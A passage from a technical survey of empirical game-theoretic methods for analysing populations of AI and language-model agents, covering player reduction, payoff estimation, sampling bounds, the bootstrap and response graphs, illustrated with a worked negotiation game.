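5. To get B's payoff in the same small profile, run 66 A, 1 B and 33 C. For C's, run 66 A, 33 B and 1 C.
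6. Once every strategy has a payoff against every mix of opponents, solve the small game. The shares in its equilibrium are a candidate for the population of 100.

Three opponents can divide themselves among five strategies in C(7, 3) = 35 ways. Multiplying by the five choices for the single agent gives 175 full-size profiles instead of 4,598,126. Each profile still takes as much computation to run, because every run involves 100 agents.

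The small game identifies exactly which strategies are stable when everyone uses them. To test whether all 100 agents would stay with A, it uses the same comparison as the full game: an agent's payoff when all 100 use A against its payoff if it switches while the other 99 stay. Mixed equilibria are only approximate, because the method assumes that payoffs change smoothly as agents move from one strategy to another. Four players also can't use five strategies at once, so the small game can miss equilibria that depend on how all five interact.

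The smoothness assumption fails when payoffs depend on a threshold. Suppose a payment protocol works for an agent only if at least 50 of the other 99 use it, and each of them independently does so with probability 0.6. In the full game, the protocol works about 98% of the time. The small game groups the 99 agents into three blocs of 33 that each choose together, so at least two blocs must adopt the protocol. The probability of this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, which makes adopting the protocol look much riskier than it is. The small game would give the same probability for any threshold from 34 to 66.

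The method also has difficulty with network effects. Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested it on games with 12 agents and six strategies, which are small enough to solve in full. In congestion games, where an option pays less as more agents choose it, equilibria of the four-player reduction differed from the true ones by only 0.10 strategies on average. In games where agents extend credit to one another and risk default, the difference was 1.60 strategies, and it was still 1.39 with six players. A two-player reduction of the credit games also wrongly ruled out many strategies as never worth using, but a four-player reduction almost entirely removed that error.

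In most of the tests, the method still did better than moving agents in blocs, often with fewer profiles. Wellman and colleagues warn that player reduction can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but they cite a 2018 study by Brinkman of financial markets with up to 216 agents. Brinkman reduced these markets to four or six players and found that the added regret was small compared with the markets' own variability.

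### Learning payoffs from a sample

Another option is to estimate the payoffs of profiles that nobody has run. Wellman and colleagues did this for a sequential auction in which they had simulated bidders offering 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of an item's added value. To estimate what a bidder at 0.4 would earn against two at 0.3, they averaged the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5, which gave (51.5 + 44.2) / 2 = 47.85. Simulation gave 50.48. The estimate correctly implies that a bidder earning 51.5 at 0.3 should not switch to 0.4, but it puts the loss from switching at 3.65 instead of 1.02.

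Averaging makes sense here because 0.4 lies halfway between 0.3 and 0.5. There is no obvious halfway point between two language models or two prompts. But there is a halfway point between two populations, such as one that is 40% Opus and another that is 60% Opus.

Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, use population shares in this way. Their algorithm first draws many mixes of strategies at random. For each mix, it draws a strategy for every player, runs the resulting profile and records the payoffs. A single run gives a very noisy estimate of the payoffs in its mix, but a neural network trained on all the runs can learn to predict each strategy's payoff in any mix. The algorithm then uses the network to find a candidate equilibrium, runs more profiles near it, retrains the network and solves again. In the experiments it repeated this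 loop ten times, so half of the runs went to regions where an equilibrium seemed likely.

The method needs many players that the analyst knows to be interchangeable, at least within roles, and payoffs that follow a pattern the network can learn. On games with 100 players and five strategies, Sokota and colleagues used at most 5,000 runs. Their method matched an earlier learning method on congestion games and had much lower regret on harder games. It also did well in games with 10,000 players, but preliminary experiments suggested that it handles added strategies less well when players don't far outnumber strategies.

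All these games were defined by formulas, so the researchers could calculate the true regret. An analyst with real agents would have to estimate it by running more profiles drawn from the candidate equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues used 1,000 extra runs per candidate in the 100-player games. The estimates were quite accurate for congestion games but often too high for the harder games. With 100 language-model agents in each run, checking one candidate this way would mean running an agent 100,000 times.

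### Completing a two-player table

An analyst can run some of the cells in a two-player payoff table and estimate the others by matrix completion. This method assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few basic rows. Suppose agent X earns 2, 4 and 6 against three opponents, while agent Y earns 3 and 6 against the first two. If the table has rank one, Y's row must be 1.5 times X's, so the missing payoff is 9.

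In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) run a random selection of agent pairs, estimate the missing payoffs by completing the table at a chosen rank, and calculate α-Rank from the result. They justify this by arguing that agents with similar skills should get similar payoffs against others. For m strategies and rank r, the number of cells required grows in proportion to m × r × log m, instead of m² for the full table. On selected real games with noise-free payoffs, the method needed 60–80% fewer cells.

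But many real tables don't have low rank. The table Du and colleagues list for 888 versions of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, has a rank of 888, and they approximated it with a rank of 32. If the payoffs are chances of winning, the analyst can also convert them to log-odds before completing the table. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) found that this generally gave the smallest ranking errors in a soccer game. It recommends completion mainly when running every profile even once is impractical.

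Completion is risky for language-model agents because it can miss a surprising result between two particular agents. If the third opponent succeeded with a prompt injection against Y, Y's payoff might be 0 instead of 9, and this could not be inferred from the other five cells. A single error of that size can reverse an arrow in the response graph.

The analyst can also choose cells one at a time instead of at random. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a range of plausible values for each unknown payoff, partly from the results for related payoffs. At each step, the method samples the payoff with the highest expected information gain about the ranking. This avoids runs on cells that hardly affect the ranking, but how well the method chooses depends on the model's assumptions about which payoffs are related.

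### Searching outward from a candidate

Checking one candidate equilibrium takes far fewer runs than filling the table. Suppose 100 interchangeable agents all use A, and there are four other strategies. To check whether this is stable, the analyst needs only five profiles, the one in which every agent uses A and the four in which a single agent switches to another strategy. Checking a mix of A and B takes 401 profiles. The agents can be divided between A and B in 101 ways, and the analyst needs another 300 profiles to find the payoff to each of the three outside strategies against all 100 possible divisions of the other 99 agents.

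Minimum-regret-first search, which Wellman and colleagues attribute to Jordan and co-authors, is a way to find pure equilibria. For each profile it has run, it records the largest gain found so far from one agent switching strategy. It then picks the profile where that gain is smallest, runs one of the untested switches from it, and updates the recorded gains. Once it has tested every switch from a profile, the largest gain is that profile's regret.

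In the earlier negotiation game, the search might start at Tough–Tough and move to Fair–Tough, which is better for the first owner, then to Fair–Fair, which is better for the second. It would then test the three remaining switches from Fair–Fair, find that none benefits the owner who switches, and stop after running six of the nine profiles. It would have found one of the game's three equilibria but missed Tough–Soft and Soft–Tough, because it never ran them.

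To search for mixed equilibria, the analyst starts with a small set of strategies, runs every profile that uses only those strategies, solves that smaller game and tests whether one agent would gain by switching to a strategy outside the set. If so, the analyst adds that strategy and repeats. This assumes that some equilibrium uses only a few strategies. In the worst case, the search runs every profile in the full game, but Wellman and colleagues report that minimum-regret-first search typically confirms a low-regret profile after exploring only a small fraction of them.

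For two players with m strategies each and noise-free payoffs between 0 and 1, 2m − 1 runs are enough to find a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, with a regret of at most 0.5. The analyst picks any strategy for player 1, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that. Player 2 plays its best response, while player 1 plays its initial strategy and its best response with equal probability. With the 13 models of Shapira and colleagues, this would take 25 runs instead of 169, but a regret of up to half the payoff range is a weak guarantee. In the worst case, finding an exact equilibrium requires running every combination.

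These searches require running the next profile. That isn't possible with a fixed set of records, so *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* compares candidates by how likely they are to have low regret.

### From pairs to populations

Most of the detailed studies of language-model agents covered here use two-player games. Shapira and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues both put one agent on each side of a deal. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) studies two price-setting agents with six strategies and 40 runs per cell. The 36 cells contain 21 distinct profiles, so 840 runs are enough to fill the table. Ten sellers with the same six strategies would have 3,003 profiles and need 120,120 runs.

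A two-player table can describe a large population if its members meet in random pairs and no deal affects any other. But when several agents compete for one item or share a resource, a third agent can change what the first two earn. Two-player studies therefore can't show whether a pricing strategy that does well against one rival would do well against nine, or whether a small group of unusual agents would change the behaviour of a whole market. Project Deal had many traders, but its markets were either all Opus or about half Opus and half Haiku.

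*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total falls short of 120, everyone risks losing what they have kept. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents contributed almost exactly 2 units per player per round and always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, which could leave the pool at 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents tended to contribute more than needed, so they could still reach the target after the same replacement. A reduced or smoothed payoff table can easily hide this kind of threshold.

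The size of the population also affected which model did best. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. A population of six forms a single group, in which whoever pays least always has the highest expected payoff, and this favoured Qwen. With 30 agents meeting in randomly drawn groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents.

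No group in these experiments contained more than two different models. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations if the order doesn't matter, and the experiments covered 55 of them. The calculation doesn't need the other 155 because it assumes that new models arrive too rarely for three to be present at once. That assumption is unlikely to hold in an open market. Running all 210 combinations at three levels of risk, with ten games each, would take 6,300 games, compared with 3,950 in the whole study.

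## Deciding how many runs each combination needs

One wrong payoff can remove an equilibrium from the map. Suppose an analyst of the negotiation game runs Fair against Fair a few times, gets several failed deals by chance, and records an average of 2.9 instead of 4. Soft, which earns 3 against Fair, now looks like the best response to Fair, so Fair–Fair no longer appears to be an equilibrium. If the analyst looks only for pure equilibria, they will report Tough–Soft and Soft–Tough and predict that one owner earns three times as much as the other.

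An analyst who allowed mixed strategies would get closer to the truth. The mistaken table has an equilibrium in which both owners use Fair with probability 10/11 and Soft with probability 1/11. In the true game, an owner who uses this mix against another owner using it earns about 3.91, but could earn 4 by always using Fair. The mix therefore has a regret of only 0.09, although the error in the table was 1.1.

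### From payoff errors to regret

There is a limit to how much regret such errors can hide. Suppose every payoff in the estimated table is within ε of the true one. The payoffs of mixed profiles are weighted averages of these payoffs, so they are also within ε. Let u be the true payoffs, û the estimated ones, σ an equilibrium of the estimated table, and s′ any strategy that player i could switch to. Then:

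uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) + ε

ûᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + ε

ûᵢ(σ) + ε ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2ε

The middle line holds because σ is an equilibrium of the estimated table, and the other two hold because no estimated payoff is off by more than ε. Player i can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching to another strategy in the true restricted game, so σ has a regret of at most 2ε in that game. Player i could still gain more by switching to a strategy outside the restricted game.

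The limit of twice the error can't be lowered, because some games reach it. In the true negotiation game, Soft earns 3 against Soft, and Tough earns 6 against Soft. If the analyst overestimates the first payoff by 1.5 and underestimates the second by 1.5, both estimates are 4.5, and Soft–Soft looks like an equilibrium. Its true regret is 3, which is twice the error in each estimate.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that the result also holds in the other direction, so every true equilibrium has regret of at most 2ε in the estimated table. An analyst who keeps every profile with estimated regret up to 2ε therefore misses no equilibrium of the restricted game. Some of the profiles kept will not be equilibria, but none has true regret above 4ε. In the opening example, this rule would have kept Fair–Fair, whose estimated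 regret is 0.1.

### Runs needed to get every arrow right

To use these limits, the analyst has to know how many runs make the errors small enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average of independent runs is far from its true value, provided that the result of each run lies in a known range. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, by Mark Rowland and colleagues, uses it to find how many runs of each profile are enough to get every arrow in the response graph right:

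N > 8 (M/Δ)² log(2|S|K/δ)

- N is the number of runs of each profile.
- M is the largest size a payoff can have, so the payoff from every run lies between −M and M.
- Δ is the smallest difference that any one-player change of strategy makes to that player's payoff.
- |S| is the number of profiles and K the number of players.
- δ is the accepted probability that at least one arrow is wrong, and log is the natural logarithm.

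An arrow can reverse only if at least one of the two payoffs it compares is off by Δ/2 or more. With N runs, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the chance of such an error below δ/(|S|K) for each payoff, so the chance of one anywhere in the table's |S|K payoffs is below δ. Without the division by |S|K, each payoff could have a 5% chance of an error this large, and a table with 162 payoffs could contain about eight on average.

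| | Negotiation game | Nine agents in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff range | −3 to 3 | −1 to 1 |
| Smallest gap, Δ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Profiles, \|S\| | 9 | 81 |
| Players, K | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted error, δ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calculation | 8 × 9 × log 720 | 8 × 100 × log 6,480 |
| Runs per profile | 474 | about 7,021 |
| Runs in total | 4,266 | about 569,000 |

The payoffs in the negotiation game range from 0 to 6. Subtracting 3 from all of them makes M equal to 3 and doesn't change any arrows. The calculation assumes that the payoffs from single deals also stay between 0 and 6. If a deal could give a payoff anywhere from 0 to 12, M would be 6 and each profile would need 1,895 runs.

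The smallest gap affects the number of runs far more than the confidence level does. In the nine-agent example, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 18% to the runs, but reducing the smallest gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies them by 100. Symmetry reduces both the number of profiles and the runs each one needs. If the two owners in the negotiation game are interchangeable, there are six profiles to run and nine payoffs to estimate, so 424 runs of each profile are enough, or 2,544 in total.

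The formula can also show whether a finished study had enough runs. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, the study of price-setting agents, has 36 cells with 40 runs each. That is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every arrow is correct only if the smallest gap is more than about 63% of the payoff range. Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between 253 agents, which is fewer than two for each ordered pair. Their data can show how an agent does on average against many opponents, but an arrow between two particular profiles would be little better than a guess.

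Most arrows are probably more reliable than these figures suggest, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for payoffs that swing between the two ends of their range. If Fair agents nearly always split a deal evenly, a few dozen runs might be enough. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) uses bounds that account for the observed variance and give the same guarantees with far fewer runs. In 2019, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues derived an alternative that uses Rademacher averages to bound the errors in all the payoffs together instead of one at a time. At 90% confidence, it can be tighter than the Hoeffding bound only in games with more than about 50 million payoffs.

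All of these bounds assume that one run does not affect the next, though the two sides' payoffs within a run may depend on each other. The runs must also cover the situations that the table is meant to describe. After 474 negotiations over one bicycle, an analyst knows the payoffs for that bicycle quite well but may know little about the payoffs for leases.

### Stopping when the arrows are clear

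An analyst can't use the formula to plan a study without knowing Δ, which depends on the payoffs that the study is meant to find. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, avoids the problem by deciding when to stop as the data come in. The letters UCB stand for "upper confidence bound". It works as follows:

1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy. Each pair is an arrow whose direction is still unknown.
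2. Pick a profile that belongs to at least one pair on the list, and run it once.
3. Update that profile's average payoffs and the confidence interval around each of them.
4. If the two intervals for a pair no longer overlap, draw the arrow towards the higher payoff and take the pair off the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty.

Larger gaps need fewer runs, because the number required grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap. Against a Soft opponent, Tough earns 3 more than Soft, while against a Fair opponent, Fair earns only 1 more than Soft, so the first arrow takes roughly a ninth as many runs as the second. The intervals have to be somewhat wider than in a study of fixed size, because the algorithm checks them after every run and each check is another chance to draw a wrong conclusion.

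The algorithm can choose the next profile at random among those with unsettled arrows, favour those with many unsettled arrows, or favour those with the fewest runs so far. It can also pick one pair of profiles and run both until the arrow between them is settled.

Rowland and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a two-player, two-strategy game at 90% confidence. It took 244 runs to get the whole graph right. When they specified that the game was symmetric and that one player's win was the other's loss, the algorithm needed only 20 runs, all of the same profile.

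A game between ten soccer-playing programs was much harder. It has 100 profiles and 900 arrows, and the versions of the algorithm that required fully separate intervals used up the budget of 100,000 runs without finishing. The versions that settled one pair at a time got more arrows wrong when set to a higher confidence level, because they used most of their runs on a few close comparisons and had little left for the rest. Versions that allowed a small overlap between intervals needed about a tenth as many runs in randomly generated games and still made few errors, but they lose the guarantee. In all these tests, the researchers drew wins and losses at random from a known payoff table, which let them count the wrong arrows. An analyst with deployed agents couldn't do that, so a poorly allocated budget would be harder to notice.

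**Exact ties stop the algorithm from finishing.** If two payoffs are equal, their intervals shrink around the same value and keep overlapping. Rowland and colleagues exclude ties from their guarantee for this reason, and no other adaptive method is guaranteed to stop either. Ties are quite likely among AI agents, since two prompts that differ only in wording may lead to the same deals. Near-ties can take too many runs to be practical. In Wellman and colleagues' three-bidder auction, one equilibrium depended on a payoff difference of 0.1. If a single auction could pay anything from 0 to 100, the formula would require about 16 million runs per profile to guarantee the direction of that arrow.

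Before starting, the analyst should choose the smallest payoff difference that matters and treat anything smaller as a tie. An owner is unlikely to change agents to gain a cent per deal.

### Running only what affects the answer

An analyst who only wants the equilibria can leave many arrows unsettled, because they don't affect the final result. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues do this with progressive sampling. Their algorithm starts with a small number of runs of every profile and calculates the largest likely error, ε. Any profile with an estimated regret above 2ε can't be a pure equilibrium, so the algorithm drops it and takes a larger sample of the rest. In the negotiation game, Soft–Soft has a regret of 3, so it is certain to drop out once ε is below 0.75. That takes about 211 runs per profile, compared with the 474 needed to settle every arrow. A search for mixed equilibria can drop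 only strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes another way to reduce sampling, which is to stop sampling any payoff once its own error is small enough.

An analyst who wants an α-Rank ranking can use the information-gain method from *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, by Tabish Rashid and colleagues. The method estimates how much a run would reveal by taking several possible results and, for each one, calculating the rankings for many payoff tables that would be plausible after it. The researchers compared the method with ResponseGraphUCB.

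One of their test games has two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, the second good agent beats the first 55% of the time, and the two bad agents are exactly even. The true ranking gives all the weight to the second good agent, so the order of the bad agents doesn't matter. ResponseGraphUCB still divided its runs between the good pair and the bad pair, and used many of them trying to settle the bad pair's exact tie. The information-gain method concentrated its runs on the good pair.

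In that small game, it wasn't much more accurate than ResponseGraphUCB for the same number of runs. It had a clear advantage in a game with three good agents and five bad ones, but this advantage depended on how it measured uncertainty, and one version did poorly. The gap grew when the researchers gave both methods extra information about the structure of the payoffs.

Choosing what to run next takes a lot of computation. In a game with four strategies per player, each choice required 80,000 calculations of α-Rank, because the method considered 16 payoffs, ten imagined results for each payoff, and 500 plausible tables for each result. This is worthwhile if a single run is slow or expensive, as a long negotiation between language models can be, but the amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the table. The theoretical guarantee applies only to a version that plans all its runs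 in advance, which takes too much computation to use, and it assumes that no two payoffs are equal.

A table built this way is of little use for anything but the ranking. If someone later adds an agent that beats both good agents but loses to one of the bad ones, the order of the bad agents may start to matter, and the analyst will have few runs to determine it.

When the budget runs out with some arrows unsettled, the analyst can still work out how much they matter. Checking every possible graph soon becomes impractical, since twenty unsettled arrows allow 2²⁰ graphs, or just over a million. Rowland and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest weight that α-Rank could assign to each profile by turning the question into a shortest-path problem, which standard methods can solve. This range can be wider than necessary because the method ignores links between arrows. For example, if one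 payoff is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the third can't be higher than the first.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the recorded runs themselves instead of assuming the worst case. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, introduced it for estimated payoff tables. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each profile, draw runs at random from its records until there are as many as in the original sample. The same run can come up more than once.
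2. Average the drawn runs to make a new payoff table.
3. Recalculate the result of interest, such as the regret of a particular profile or the direction of an arrow.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Suppose Fair met Fair ten times, earning 5 in each of eight deals and nothing in two failures, and Soft always earns 3 against Fair. Fair's average payoff is 4. Fair does better than Soft in about 88% of resamples, they tie in 9%, and the arrow reverses in 3%. The 95% interval for Fair's payoff runs from 2.5 to 5, so ten runs make the arrow likely but leave some doubt.

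The bootstrap can't account for events that never occurred in the sample. Even if one deal in five fails, there is an 11% chance of seeing no failures in ten runs. Every resample would then give a payoff of 5, and the interval would have no width. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals can be too optimistic when results are skewed or contain outliers, and prefer other methods for work that requires high certainty. Agents that occasionally fail badly can produce such results. If a prompt injection succeeds in one negotiation in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that 50 runs will include no successful injection.

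The width of the confidence intervals also depends on what the analyst resamples. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 methods of producing a negotiating agent, most of them learning algorithms. The same algorithm can produce very different agents depending on the random seed used in training, so they trained ten agents with each algorithm and resampled the agents instead of the 20,000 negotiations they had for every pair. Resampling only the negotiations would have given very narrow intervals for those particular agents and ignored what another round of training might produce. In one version of their game, the two best algorithms had regrets of 0.002 ± 0.020 and 0.010 ± 0.046, so the data don't show which was better.

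With language-model agents, the analyst often needs to resample scenarios rather than individual runs. For example, 200 negotiations might consist of 20 scenarios with ten runs each. If average payoffs vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 2, and runs within a scenario vary with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the overall average is about 0.45. An analyst who treated all 200 runs as independent would get about 0.16, making the confidence interval almost three times too narrow.

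Even a well-designed bootstrap covers only the variation that the analyst sampled. Its intervals leave out errors in the simulator, strategies missing from the table, and changes that a developer makes to a model after the runs. They can also mix uncertainty about the payoffs with variation in which equilibrium the solver returns. If the analyst solves each resampled table afresh, the solver may return different equilibria for different resamples, which spreads out the results even when the payoffs barely change. Li and Wellman reduce this problem by always looking for the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the one that spreads probability most evenly over the strategies, but they note that it is not always unique.

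### Why a computed equilibrium can jump

A slight change in the payoffs changes the regret of a given profile only slightly, but it can completely change the equilibrium that a solver returns. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove both points in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the sum of the two players' regrets.

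Let A be the table of the row player's payoffs, p the row player's mixed strategy and q the column player's. The payoff that the row player actually gets appears in both regrets with opposite signs and cancels out, which leaves:

exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q. The second is the lowest payoff the column player could hold the row player to, given p. If no payoff changes by more than ε, neither term can either, so exploitability changes by at most 2ε.

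Nie and colleagues use Matching Pennies with a stake of ε to show that a solver's answer can jump. For any stake above zero, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. At a stake of zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and many common solvers return a pure one, such as always choosing heads. A tiny change in the payoffs can therefore move the probability of heads from 50% to 100%. The exploitability hardly changes, because it is only 2ε when both players always choose heads at a stake of ε.

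The argument behind the 2ε result applies to any game, so a payoff error of ε changes each player's regret by at most 2ε even when both players can gain. The sum of two players' regrets can then change by up to 4ε, because their payoffs don't cancel as they do in zero-sum games.

The negotiation game shows how much a jump can matter to owners. Its three pure equilibria all have total payoffs of 8. If an analyst reports whichever has the highest estimated total, an error of 0.01 can change the prediction from 4 for each owner to 6 for one and 2 for the other. The same error changes each equilibrium's regret by no more than 0.02, so an analyst who reported all three regrets would give nearly the same answer either way.

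The regret has to be estimated from new runs, however, because a computed equilibrium always has zero regret in the table that produced it, even if that table is badly wrong, as happened with Soft–Soft. For Fair–Fair with interchangeable owners, the new runs need to cover only three profiles. About 1,379 runs of each, or 4,137 in total, would put the estimated regret within 0.5 of its true value at 95% confidence. Estimating all six distinct profiles to the same accuracy would take about 10,200 runs.

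## Drawing the response graph

Once the payoffs have error margins, the analyst can draw the graph. Published graphs with nearly the same name differ in whether they connect profiles or single agents, and in whether they include every profitable change or only the best one.

| Graph | Points | Arrows | Arrows in the negotiation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response graph | Profiles | Every change that benefits the player who makes it | 18 |
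| Best-response graph between profiles | Profiles | Each player's best change | 12 |
| Best-response graph between strategies | Strategies | From each strategy to the best reply to it | 3 |
| Head-to-head graph | Strategies | From the lower earner to the higher earner when two strategies meet | 3 |

### Arrows between profiles

Biggar and Shames (2022) argue in *The graph structure of two-player games* that the full response graph captures a game's underlying structure. Rock–Paper–Scissors is still the same game if the winner gets $2 instead of $1, and its arrows don't change. The arrows alone are enough to find every pure equilibrium.

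Mixed equilibria also depend on the size of the gains. In the negotiation game, a population of 60% Tough and 40% Soft is in equilibrium, because both earn 2.4 and Fair would earn 2.2. If Tough earned 12 against Soft instead of 6, every arrow would stay the same, but the equilibrium would move to about 82% Tough. Labelling each arrow with its gain keeps this information and produces what Biggar and Shames call a weighted response graph. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, keeps the sizes by printing the payoffs for every pairing of models. It colours the cells on a scale where light red marks the payoff at the underlying game's Nash equilibrium and green marks the payoff when both players cooperate.

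The best-response graph between profiles keeps an arrow only if the player moves to their best response. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, credit it to a 1993 paper by Young. It has the same pure equilibria as the full response graph but can omit routes to them. In the negotiation game, the full graph has routes to Fair–Fair from both Tough–Tough and Soft–Soft, but the best-response graph has neither. At Tough–Tough, an owner could gain 1 by switching to Fair, and the other owner would then switch to Fair as well. The best-response graph omits the first switch because that owner would gain 2 by switching to Soft instead.

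The two graphs can differ even more when there are many strategies. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) cites results on two-player games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties. As the number of strategies grows, the share of these games in which best responses lead from every profile to some pure equilibrium falls towards zero. If players can make any profitable change, the share rises towards one. With three players and very many strategies, however, every profile that isn't an equilibrium has a best-response route to every pure equilibrium in about 98.7% of such games. These shares give equal weight to every possible ordering of the payoffs, and the payoffs among related language models probably don't look random. Still, the results are a good reason to keep the full graph in a two-player study with dozens of agents.

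Authors also treat ties differently. Biggar and Shames draw arrows in both directions between tied profiles, while Johnston and colleagues draw none. Suppose Soft and Fair both earned 4 against Fair. Fair–Fair would still be a sink with no arrows for ties, but not with arrows both ways, because one owner could switch from Fair to Soft without earning less, and the other would then gain by switching to Tough.

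### Arrows between strategies

To build the best-response graph, the analyst finds the reply with the highest payoff against each strategy and draws an arrow from the strategy to that reply. In the negotiation game, Tough points to Soft, Soft points to Tough, and Fair points to itself.

With two interchangeable players and no ties, a strategy that points to itself gives a pure equilibrium in which both players use it, and two strategies that point to each other give two pure equilibria, one for each way of assigning the strategies to the players. The loop between Tough and Soft therefore represents both Tough–Soft and Soft–Tough.

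A loop of three or more strategies contains no pure equilibrium. If A points to B, B to C and C to A, players who take turns switching to their best reply can pass through six profiles and return to where they started. Another profitable switch might lead out of the loop to an equilibrium, but the graph between strategies wouldn't show it.

The three arrows for the negotiation game don't show that Fair also improves on Tough against a Tough opponent, so the route from Tough–Tough to Fair–Fair disappears here too. They also don't show how close the alternatives are. For example, Soft scores only 1 less than Fair against a Fair opponent. The graph is simpler, though. For nine agents in pairs, it has nine arrows, while the full response graph has 81 profiles and 648 arrows.

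*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) also uses strategies as points, but calls the result a response graph. Roughly, its arrows run from a strategy to one that players prefer. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, they run from the loser of a meeting to the winner. The same head-to-head rule would mislead in the negotiation game. Tough earns more than Fair when the two meet (2 against 1) and more than Soft (6 against 2), so Fair and Soft would both point to Tough. Tough would look like the strongest strategy, even though two Tough negotiators earn nothing from each other.

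### Arrows with a frequency

A plain arrow doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so in 2024 Li and Wellman drew a graph that showed how often each arrow appeared. They treated each of their 17 methods of producing a negotiating agent as one strategy in a meta-game. They made a million payoff tables by resampling the trained agents, and counted the tables in which each method was the best reply to each of the others.

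An analyst of language-model agents can follow the same procedure:

1. Choose which graph to draw and the smallest payoff difference that matters.
2. Resample the data with the bootstrap to make a new payoff table.
3. Find the best reply to each strategy in that table. If another reply comes within the chosen difference of it, record a tie.
4. Repeat many times, and work out the share of tables in which each arrow appears.
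5. Draw the frequent arrows solid and the rarer ones thin or dashed, and label each with its average lead over the next-best reply.
6. To report a pattern such as a cycle, count the tables that contain the whole pattern.

For a full response graph, step 3 compares the payoffs at the two ends of each arrow instead.

Li and Wellman used a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, but they value individual goods differently and don't know each other's values. One version allowed up to ten rounds, and players lost nothing by waiting. The other allowed up to thirty, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the game and each delay reduced the value of a deal by 6.5%.

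Two of the 17 methods were hand-written strategies called Tough and Soft. Tough always asks for as much as it can get and never accepts an offer, while Soft accepts every offer. Tough was the best reply to Soft, as in the invented game. Against opponents playing the equilibrium, Tough had a regret of 1.80 and Soft 3.19 when waiting was free. When waiting was costly, Tough's regret rose to 4.54 and Soft's fell to 1.92. The better choice between them therefore depends on the rules of the negotiation, and a graph drawn for one set of rules may be wrong for another.

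The study also shows why best replies can be more informative than average scores. With free waiting, one method had a higher average score across all opponents than another (6.09 versus 5.98), but also a higher regret against equilibrium opponents (0.48 versus 0.045). Li and Wellman warn that success against weak opponents can distort the averages.

Many methods had arrows to themselves in a sizeable share of the tables, especially those that train an agent against itself. This fits earlier findings that such agents become too specialised in playing against their own kind. But the method with the lowest regret in both versions also often had an arrow to itself, so such an arrow isn't evidence of a weak agent.

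**Showing every plausible best reply** is an alternative to frequencies. If each estimated payoff is within r of the true one, the truly best reply can trail the apparent best by at most 2r, for the same reason that payoff errors of ε can hide a regret of up to 2ε. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) uses this kind of rule to find a set of options that contains the best one with high probability. In the negotiation game, with an error margin of 0.6 and estimates that happen to match the true payoffs, the arrows would be:

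| Opponent | Leading reply | Lowest payoff still in contention | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Soft, with 2 | 0.8 | Soft, and Fair with 1 |
| Fair | Fair, with 4 | 2.8 | Fair, and Soft with 3 |
| Soft | Tough, with 6 | 4.8 | Tough |

Only the arrow from Soft to Tough is settled. Halving the margin of error to 0.3 would take about four times as many runs and would leave a single arrow from each strategy.

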